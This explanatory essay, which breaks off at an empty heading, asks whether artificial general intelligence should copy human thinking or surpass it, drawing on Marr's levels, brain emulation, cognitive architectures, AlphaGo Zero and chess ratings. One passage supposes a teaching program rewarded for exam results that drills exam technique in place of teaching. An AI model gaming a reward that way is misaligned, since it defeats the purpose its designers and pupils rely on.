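# Copying or Surpassing the Human Mind as the Aim of Artificial General Intelligence

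## What is the difference between copying human thinking and surpassing it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. A machine far above human level on nearly every task that matters to people would be a superintelligence. Researchers have worked towards general machine intelligence since the 1950s without agreeing on the goal. Some want a machine that thinks the way people do, while others want one that does the work as well as people, or much better, whatever its design.

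The similar terms "human-like" and "human-level" help to hide the disagreement. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define human-like intelligence as thinking by processes comparable to those of humans, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as humans do. Neither implies the other, because the first concerns a machine's design and the second its results. A machine could match people by means quite foreign to them, and a machine organised like a human mind could still be bad at most things.

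| | Human-level | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like design** | A brain emulation running at normal speed | The same emulation running much faster |
| **Other design** | A system of alien design that performs about as well as a person | A chess engine |

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a brain. Nobody has built one of a human being, but the idea is useful because it lets us vary ability while keeping the design fixed. At normal speed, an emulation of an ordinary person would have ordinary abilities. At a thousand times that speed, it would do almost three years of thinking in a day and would beat the best people at any task where time is what limits them. It would gain nothing on problems that the person could never solve, however long they had. A chess engine is also superhuman, but it works by searching through far more positions than any player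 could consider. It is harder to find real machines that have human-level ability but a non-human design, because machines built unlike people tend to be far better than them at some things and worse at others.

The chess engine also plays only chess, and breadth is a separate question from ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser explained that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate.

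### What counts as a copy

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) gave researchers a way to say which part of a mind they mean. He held that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a cash register.

The computational level is what the machine does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect buying nothing to cost nothing, the order of the goods to make no difference, paying for two piles separately to cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item to cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level is how the machine does it, which includes a way of writing the numbers (Arabic, Roman, binary) and a procedure, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying when a column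 passes nine. The implementation level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register on different hardware. Marr also mentions a working computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

"Copying" a mind means something different at each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, anything that solves the same problem counts as a copy, so a calculator copies an accountant doing arithmetic. At the algorithmic level, a copy has to use similar representations and steps. Mistakes are good evidence of whether it does, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Marr and Tomaso Poggio designed a procedure for recovering depth from the images in the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. The same kind of evidence favoured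 a later procedure of theirs, which solved the same problem and relied on the same theory. At the implementation level, a copy has to reproduce the nerve cells and their connections.

Language models are a newer example. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the internals of three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as a generalised helix, a coil that rises as it turns. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices, in a procedure they call the "Clock" algorithm. It resembles finding the time five hours after four by turning a clock's hand, without columns or carrying. If this is right, the models compute the same sums as a schoolchild by a quite different method.

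"Human-like", in the sense of using comparable processes, is therefore mostly a claim about the algorithmic level, and we can infer little from a difference there about what a machine can achieve. Marr saw only a difference of algorithm in the old objection that computers could not match brains because brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time. A programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one, so this difference is no reason to think a computer could not perform the same tasks.

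Marr thought the computational level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Only aerodynamics makes sense of the feathers. An engineer could take that as a reason to leave the feathers out. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, are more cautious. They sort proposals for brain-inspired AI by Marr's levels:

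- Working out the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces, belongs to the computational level.
- Building "digital twins" of sensory systems from neural data belongs to the algorithmic level.
- Modelling a whole brain in biophysical detail belongs to the implementation level.

They expect the detailed model to be many years away and very inefficient to run. But they warn that relying heavily on the computational or algorithmic level may miss details that make people robust in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can say in advance which details those are. They would keep human perception and the capacity for cooperation, and try to leave out bias and warfare.

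### Simulation and emulation

A machine can also reproduce a person's behavior without reproducing its causes. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, using terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the original's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce the inner causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same inner causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

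Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But the diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it, so a great many different inner workings could produce the same text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

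This thought experiment concerns one person and one book. A model that learns from the writing of millions of people has much more evidence about people in general, but hardly more about that diarist's childhood. The argument does show that a good imitation of someone's words is weak evidence of a copy of their mind.

The definition of emulation depends on the phrase "at some chosen level of detail", but Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They set minimum requirements for calling something a brain emulation, including the wiring, the cell types and the way connections change with experience, and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. Accuracy is measured separately. As with the earlier distinction between design and performance, a model could meet every construction requirement and still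 predict its brain badly. Other researchers use the terms more loosely, and Mineault and colleagues classify detailed brain models as "simulation".

### How developers train language models

Most systems people now discuss as possible AGI are built around large language models, which are neural networks with billions of parameters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training adjusts these parameters automatically using large datasets. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people, and then train it further. They do not write the methods the network uses. Anthropic, an AI company, says in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that its Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are inscrutable to the developers.

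Imitation learning trains a system to do what its demonstrators would do. Predicting human text is one form of it, with the writers as demonstrators. This training copies only behaviour, and the network can learn any internal procedure that produces the right words, so a model could learn to do sums by a method no human uses. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, such as a won game or a working program. It needs no human example, so nothing in the method sets human performance as the target. Developers often use both on the same model.

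Training that imitates people can still produce very unhuman failures. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place the training objective at Marr's computational level and look for its effects on behaviour. They report that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29. The likely reason for GPT-4's gap is that 30 appears more often in ordinary text.

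### Where the two aims came from

Both aims already appear in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Alan Turing, a mathematician, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom the interrogator cannot see, and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. A player succeeds by resembling a person, including a person's weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gives an answer that is off by 100.

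Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to imitate a man because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the imitation game well. On this view, success in the game is a sufficient sign of thinking, but it remains unclear what failure would mean.

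Later in the paper Turing suggests building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly by a reward signal that makes the preceding behaviour more likely to recur. This is recognisably reinforcement learning. Turing also noticed that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information a pupil learns cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given, so the teacher needs another channel too, such as language. Turing ends the paper by hoping that machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

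Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) combined the aims in two sentences of *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Their goals for machines included solving problems "now reserved for humans" and improving themselves. Unlike simulating human intelligence, self-improvement has no obvious stopping point.

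The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came much later, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war. Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need one. He added that such systems might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be. Because a machine does not tire and its owners can duplicate it without twenty years of schooling, he concluded that "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability."

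Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's earlier use of the term "Artificial General Intelligence". It spread through a book that Ben Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for something better and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had rejected "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines really have minds. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, date Legg's suggestion to 2001 (Goertzel remembers "2002 or so") and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. They also quote the book's definition, which requires some self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn to solve new problems, but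 does not mention human beings.

### What people mean by AGI now

Later definitions have not clarified the difference between copying human thinking and surpassing it. OpenAI's charter, which Subasioglu and Subasioglu quote, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires more than human-level ability but ignores how the system is designed. They also note that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI by profits of more than $100 billion, which measure neither similarity to the human mind nor level of ability.

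In their framework, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, try to measure only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. But they still base what they test on the human mind, taking their ten faculties, among them attention, memory and social cognition, from research on people. They then score each system against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They admit that some of these faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have useful processes that people lack.

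Common usage of "AGI" has drifted further. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, and others mean something about souls or consciousness. He himself says AGI arrived with language models years ago. In the same article, Goertzel called the human level "an arbitrary point".

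Subasioglu and Subasioglu want to return to defining AGI by its inner organisation. Their main objection to performance-based definitions is that a target covering only results doesn't help engineers decide what to build, whereas research on human cognition suggests mechanisms to try. This objection is strong only if trying those mechanisms works better than building whatever raises the scores.

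## Does copying human methods make machines more capable?

People are the only proven example of general intelligence, so an engineer who copies them at least knows that such a design can work. People also learn from very little data. They can see a new letter once and recognise it in someone else's handwriting, or pick up the basics of a new video game in a few minutes. These two facts are most of the case for copying, which many leading AI researchers found persuasive for decades.

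### Programs that follow human steps

In 1961 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the General Problem Solver, which they meant to be both a working AI program and a model of how people solve problems (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, 2016). The program found a difference between its current position and its goal, then looked for an operation that would reduce that difference. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a smaller goal of making the operation possible.

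To find out whether people do the same, Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems. They then compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. If a student noticed that two expressions had different connectives and looked for a rule that changes connectives, that counted as a match.

This test is much stricter than checking answers, since it looks for a copy at Marr's algorithmic level. But it covers only the steps people can put into words, and people can't say much about how they recognise a face or understand a sentence.

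Later researchers wanted one set of machinery for every task. A cognitive architecture is an arrangement of memories and processes that stays the same across tasks, so that only the agent's knowledge changes. The two best known are ACT-R and Soar. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that ACT-R's builders mainly wanted to model human behaviour, while Soar's mainly wanted to build general AI agents.

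Both architectures run in cycles. Working memory holds what the agent currently perceives, wants and has recalled. Procedural memory holds if-then rules whose "if" parts test the contents of working memory. In each cycle, the architecture selects and carries out one action, which changes working memory for the next cycle. The action may also start a movement or request a fact from long-term memory. Planning and language have no modules of their own and must arise from many of these cycles. When researchers model people, they assume each cycle lasts about 50 milliseconds.

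Suppose an ACT-R model has to add 3 and 4. ACT-R's working memory is a small, fixed set of buffers, one of which holds the goal. A rule that matches this goal starts a search of long-term memory for the relevant fact. Each stored fact has an activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the model has used it, and a fact with low activation comes back slowly or not at all. Once "7" arrives in the retrieval buffer, a second rule can match and report the answer. If several rules match at once, ACT-R chooses partly by each rule's utility score.

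Soar's cycle has five phases: input, propose, select, apply and output. A Soar agent might, for example, have to measure out four litres of water with a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug. The input phase records that both jugs are empty. All the matching rules then fire in parallel, and some propose operators, such as filling the large jug or filling the small one. If the agent's knowledge favours one operator, the agent selects it, applies it and sends out the command. If not, the agent reaches what Soar's designers call an impasse. Soar then opens a substate in which the agent works out which jug to fill, perhaps by simulating the result of each choice. A process called chunking turns the answer into a new rule, so the agent does not reach the same impasse again. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation program that consults a language model at an impasse and then uses chunking to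 store the advice as a rule.

Laird's comparison of ACT-R and Soar offers some evidence that a less human-like design can make practical agents easier to build, at least for working memory. ACT-R has only a few buffers, which brings it closer to human short-term memory, but people who build practical agents with it often have to add more. Soar has no limit on working memory, so complex agents are easier to build with it, though human memory limits are harder to model.

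Neither architecture has grown into a general intelligence. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, count both among the most important and best-funded projects in the history of AI, and say that the perceived failures of such projects led researchers to try other designs. They also doubt that anyone can copy human intelligence before knowing how it works. Psychologists still disagree about what a concept is, for example, so a programmer who wants to copy human concepts has to pick a theory without knowing whether it is right.

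### What machines might borrow from human learning

Lake and colleagues made a narrower proposal. Neural networks were improving quickly in 2016, and they wanted to build on that success by adding some ingredients of human learning:

- **Intuitive physics.** Infants expect objects to persist, to be solid and to hold together.
- **Intuitive psychology.** Infants treat other people as having goals and beliefs. A child watching an expert play a game can therefore work out what the expert is trying to get and avoid.
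- **Causal models.** People explain what they see by what produced it, which lets them imagine what would have happened otherwise.
- **Compositionality.** People build new ideas from familiar parts, as they build a new written character from pen strokes.
- **Learning to learn.** Earlier tasks make later ones quicker to master.

They added that people combine slow planning with fast habits, and thought that machines should too.

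Part of their evidence came from handwriting. The standard collection for training machines to read digits has 6,000 examples of each digit, and by 2012 the best networks came very close to human accuracy on it. A person can learn a new character from one example, and can then draw new versions of it, break it into strokes and invent other characters in the same style.

The starker comparison came from Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN had learned 49 Atari games from the screen and score alone, and played 29 of them at human level or better. On Frostbite, after about 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer managed after two hours. One improved version eventually reached 83% of the professional's score, but after two hours it was below 3.5%, hardly better than random play.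 Two of the researchers who made this comparison watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within about twenty minutes. People can also switch to a new goal without retraining, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, dangers and other games, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines should not have to either.

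I think the reply is right about prior knowledge, but it weakens the case for copying people. A learner that already knows a lot will need fewer examples, however it acquired that knowledge. Lake and colleagues leave open whether people are born with intuitive physics or learn it, and they expect that future networks might learn some of their proposed ingredients from related tasks. A network that acquired the same knowledge very differently from people might do just as well at Frostbite.

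### The argument from flight

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford used early flying machines that copied birds to argue that AI researchers should stop imitating people. They described machines with flapping wings, gliders with tails modelled on bird anatomy, and a patent from the turn of the twentieth century for a flying suit with feathered wings. They thought that when nobody knew how birds stayed up, copying as much as possible was a sensible way to find out which parts mattered.

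They argued that progress came when designers stopped imitating birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability and the control of pitch and yaw as separate problems, and solved them one at a time using box kites and launch catapults. The aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, also came from experiments with artificial flyers. A bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the shape, though anyone who knows the theory can recognise an aerofoil in a gull's wing. An engineer with the kind of theory Marr wanted can therefore design a wing without copying a bird's.

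Aircraft still cannot do everything birds do, but this does not make aviation a failure. Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean.

The analogy with flight is weakest on measurement. People agree on what counts as flying and can measure speed, range and load, but they have no such agreement about general intelligence. Dietrich and colleagues say that researchers can recognise failures to build it, but that the criteria for success are "ill-defined" and philosophically controversial. A glider that flew without feathers proved that gliders do not need feathers. But if a program built without the human grasp of cause and effect passes every test, its designer may still not know whether that grasp matters for something the tests left out.

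This difficulty largely disappears for a single task with its own measure of success, such as chess. Hayes and Ford were mostly interested in tools for tasks of that kind. They looked forward to "useful idiot savants" that would mow lawns and prepare taxes, and did not want AI researchers to reproduce human intelligence at all. Their argument therefore supports building specialised machines more than it supports any particular route to AGI.

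More recently, Banerjee's *When Planes Fly Better Than Birds* applies the analogy to AlphaGo, GPT models and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, describing them as systems that exceed people in some domains without replicating human cognition. The GPT models are a less clear example, because they learned from human writing.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and programs that can make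 use of it overtake those that experts tuned by hand. The hand-built parts can also complicate a program and make it harder to scale up.

Sutton gives four main examples:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game complained that this was not how people played.
- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search.
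- In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in a competition in the 1970s.
- In computer vision, researchers first told programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later had more success with networks that learn what to look for.

These examples mainly involve giving a machine what people know about a subject, so they are weaker evidence against copying how people learn. Sutton himself wants "AI agents that can discover like we can". He disagrees with Lake and colleagues about what to build in. He warns against building in simple ideas of space, objects and multiple agents, which come close to intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Learning to learn fits his advice much better. The winning programs also start with some built-in structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution,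 which applies the same filter at every place in an image.

The lesson is also little help in predicting when a general method will win. Sutton himself writes that human knowledge "always helps in the short term", and the general method took two decades longer to win in Go than in chess.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

Go allows a more direct comparison, because DeepMind trained strong programs both with and without human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. There are too many possible games for a program to search through them all.

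Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that early versions of the original AlphaGo learned first by copying 100,000 games by top amateurs and then by playing against themselves. The version now called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules, a scoring method, and a network suited to the grid and symmetries of the board. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It starts with random parameters, so its first games are random too. Training then repeats three steps:

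1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. This search usually favours much stronger moves than the network's first guess.
2. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the winner.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the results of the search, and its forecasts come closer to the actual winners.

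A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network something better to learn from. Formally, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast of the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move a, pₐ is the network's probability and πₐ is the probability after the search. The first term penalises bad forecasts and the second penalises disagreement with the search. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large, which helps prevent the network from merely memorising its training games.

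For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from an online server. They used almost the same formula, but replaced the search result with the human player's move and gave less weight to the forecast. The human-trained player was better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

Silver and colleagues also tested how well each network predicted professionals' moves. The human-trained network was the weaker player, but it gave the highest probability to the professional's actual move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

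AlphaGo Zero then played 100-game matches against two earlier versions that had started from human games:

| Opponent | AlphaGo Zero's training | Result for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 3 days, 4.9 million games of self-play | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | 40 days, 29 million games, larger network | 89–11 |

The 100–0 result overstates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes separately and found that each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

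AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, but started from human games and kept some hand-built features. Its rating was 4,858, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Master had also beaten the strongest human professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games had not limited it to human level. Human examples were therefore unnecessary in Go, and they may have been a modest handicap. A system trained only to imitate human players did much worse, although the players it imitated were amateurs.

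AlphaGo Zero's play resembled human play in some ways. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, though it later played new variations more often. But it learned to handle "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training. The larger network was stronger, yet after 40 days of training it matched professionals on 51.3% of moves, slightly more than the weaker version had.

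### Learning from human text

Defenders of copying can best answer the evidence from Go by pointing out that the systems that became general were large language models, which learned from human text. A single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned only to play Go.

The success of language models is evidence for using human data more than for copying human methods, since the models found their own ways of reproducing what people write. Developers also used a general learning method and enormous amounts of computation, much as Sutton recommended. But the training text contained a great deal of human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero had managed without. Language models plausibly acquired from this text some of the prior knowledge that Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have, without anyone designing it in.

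David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton accept that human data gave AI its breadth. But they expect it to run out. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents must learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions if they are to become superhuman across many important subjects. They give several reasons:

- Developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system.
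- New theorems and inventions are not in the existing data.
- A system that imitates human reasoning may inherit human mistakes. If developers had trained one on the thought of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.
- When human experts score a system's proposals without seeing them tried, the system cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate.

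They would replace the experts' scores with "grounded" rewards, based on real outcomes. Someone who has eaten a cake is a better judge of the recipe than an expert who has only read it. An agent might likewise learn over months or years from exam results, heart rates or the measured strength of a new material. It might also learn to reason in a medium more efficient than human language.

The leading example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks proofs. Because it began with human examples and then learned from its own experience, AlphaProof is closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

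### When success is hard to score

Most of the evidence for learning without human examples comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. Go, chess and video games have a definite score, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Silver and colleagues say that their method applies most directly to zero-sum games in which both players can see the full state of the game. The evidence for human-like learning comes from tasks where examples are few or the goal keeps changing. Human text has proved most useful for handling a wide range of tasks, including the many everyday requests for which nobody could write down a reward.

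Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not make the leap from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. A program that wins at Go has done exactly what its designers wanted. But a teaching program rewarded for raising exam results would receive the same reward whether it taught the subject well or drilled its pupils in exam technique.

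They sketch a way to deal with this. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and would later adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. This proposal could work, but it puts human judgement back into the training, because somebody has to say what success is.

Experience in the real world is also slow. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because Go games can be simulated quickly, but nobody can run 4.9 million drug trials. Silver and Sutton mention that the slowness of such trials might slow AI self-improvement. Slow experience also limits how much an agent can learn, unless it has a good simulator or can learn a lot from each attempt, as people did with Frostbite.

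## How much do people differ in ability, compared with the gap between people and machines?

A machine that keeps improving at a task will first match a weak human performer and later the best one. The gap between those two performances, on whatever measure we choose, is the human range. If the range is narrow, a machine could go from barely useful to better than everyone before people had much time to react. If it is wide, people might live for years with machines of middling ability.

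### Yudkowsky's scale

In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the Read the Sequences website, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that the range of human ability is narrow. He says we picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because we deal only with human minds in everyday life. His own line starts with a mouse and then a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein almost together, and continues far beyond Einstein.

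Yudkowsky assumes that human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either man's. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished, because he reserves the right of the line for things like a computer the size of a planet. He took that example from science fiction, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better reason for thinking there is room above Einstein is that evolution shaped the brain for hunting and for arguing over the meat, not for physics. But this doesn't support his claim that people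 sit close together on the line, which depends on the similarity of their brains.

### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, disagrees with Yudkowsky in *The range of human intelligence*. But the article compares the human range only with lower levels of intelligence, and leaves open how far intelligence can extend above it. So even if Yudkowsky is wrong about the distance from mouse to human, he could still be right that intelligence can extend far beyond Einstein's.

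AI Impacts bases its case on what people achieve:

- A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous.
- In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100.
- Programmers supposedly differ tenfold in productivity, though people dispute this.

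Most of these people were probably above average to begin with, since they were good enough to enter the field. At the other end, some people can't do a given task at all, and AI Impacts thinks there are people at every level in between.

It also points out that similar designs can perform very differently. Runners' bodies are built almost identically, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

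The productivity figures are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose finishing a piece of research takes eight skills, and a researcher's output is proportional to the product of all eight. Someone a third better at each skill will then produce about ten times as much, because (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10. The Putnam scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions. Nearly all of the same students would have got full marks on a test of simple sums. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how much of the variation comes from general cognitive ability, and how much from learning, non-cognitive skills or separate abilities that aren't correlated.

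### What the distance is measured in

Much of this disagreement comes from using different measures. Yudkowsky compares minds by brain design, while AI Impacts mostly compares them by performance. Einstein and the village idiot can have very similar brains and still differ enormously in their ability to do physics.

IQ scores can't be used to compare the differences between people with the gap between people and machines. Test designers rank a person against others of the same age and convert the rank into a score, with 100 in the middle and usually 15 points for each standard deviation. Because the scale is based on ranking people, it can't be used to score a mouse. It also has no zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. The step from 100 to 115 may not represent the same difference in any underlying ability as the step from 130 to 145.

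The most useful measure for forecasting AI would be the engineering effort needed to build a machine at each level of ability. AI Impacts is especially interested in this measure but has no unit for it. Effort need not be proportional to the improvement in performance, since one clever idea might make a program ten times better, while a 1% gain might take a decade.

### Harmful mutations

AI Impacts uses an argument from genetics to reject an inference from human biology about how much effort it would take to improve a mediocre mind. The inference is that people's brains are almost identical but their abilities differ a lot, so perhaps only small changes separate a mediocre mind from an excellent one, and engineers could make those changes quickly.

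Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but new ones arise in each generation, so a population always carries some. The number depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ in ability because some carry more of them, or worse ones, than others.

None of those quantities depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain. We should expect people to differ in ability whether improvement is easy or almost impossible, so their differences are little evidence for either. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. As an extreme example, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but this doesn't mean that it is a small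 step from an AI with the abilities of a dead person to one with the abilities of a living person.

By this argument, we can't infer from similar brains that machines will cross the human range quickly, or from large differences in achievement that they will cross it slowly. AI Impacts thinks that knowing the causes of human differences would be more informative. For example, if spending more energy on thinking made people much smarter, that would suggest that scaling up a machine would help it a lot too.

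### A worked example from chess

More direct evidence about effort has to come from machines, and chess has one of the longest records. It also has a good scale. The Elo system rates players by their wins and losses against one another, as Stafford explains in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, a player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

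where D is the player's lead in rating points. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change nothing. Elo therefore has no true zero either, but its unit does have a fixed meaning, because a given lead is worth the same expected score anywhere on the scale.

AI Impacts puts a beginner's chess rating at about 800. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, at 2804 in December 2026. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 18, a leading chess program released in January 2026, a rating of 3627 in long games. Rounding these last two ratings to 2800 and 3600 puts the program 800 points ahead of Carlsen. Its expected score against him is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 99%.

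| Match | Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Games for the weaker player to earn one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion (2800) against beginner (800) | 2,000 | 99.999% | About 100,000 |
| Champion (2800) against strong club player (1800) | 1,000 | 99.7% | About 317 |
| Program (3600) against champion (2800) | 800 | 99.0% | About 101 |

In a 100-game match against the program, Carlsen could expect to score about one point, perhaps by drawing two games and losing the rest. Yet the program is closer to him in rating than he is to a strong club player. The human range in chess is two and a half times the program's lead over him, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all human ability falls within a narrow range.

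These figures are rough. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so a program's 3600 isn't on quite the same scale as Carlsen's 2800. Stockfish 18 is rated 3553 on Computer Chess Index's list for short games and 3665 on its list for very long ones. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics* (2026) gives it 3829 and 4093 on two lists for variants of chess. The 2,000-point human range also comes from linking many smaller gaps, because no champion plays 100,000 games against a beginner.

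We also don't know how much higher a chess rating could go. Stockfish gained only 22 points in long games between April 2022 and January 2026. It may be getting close to perfect play, or the best programs may draw with each other so often that ratings can hardly separate them.

### How long machines took to cross

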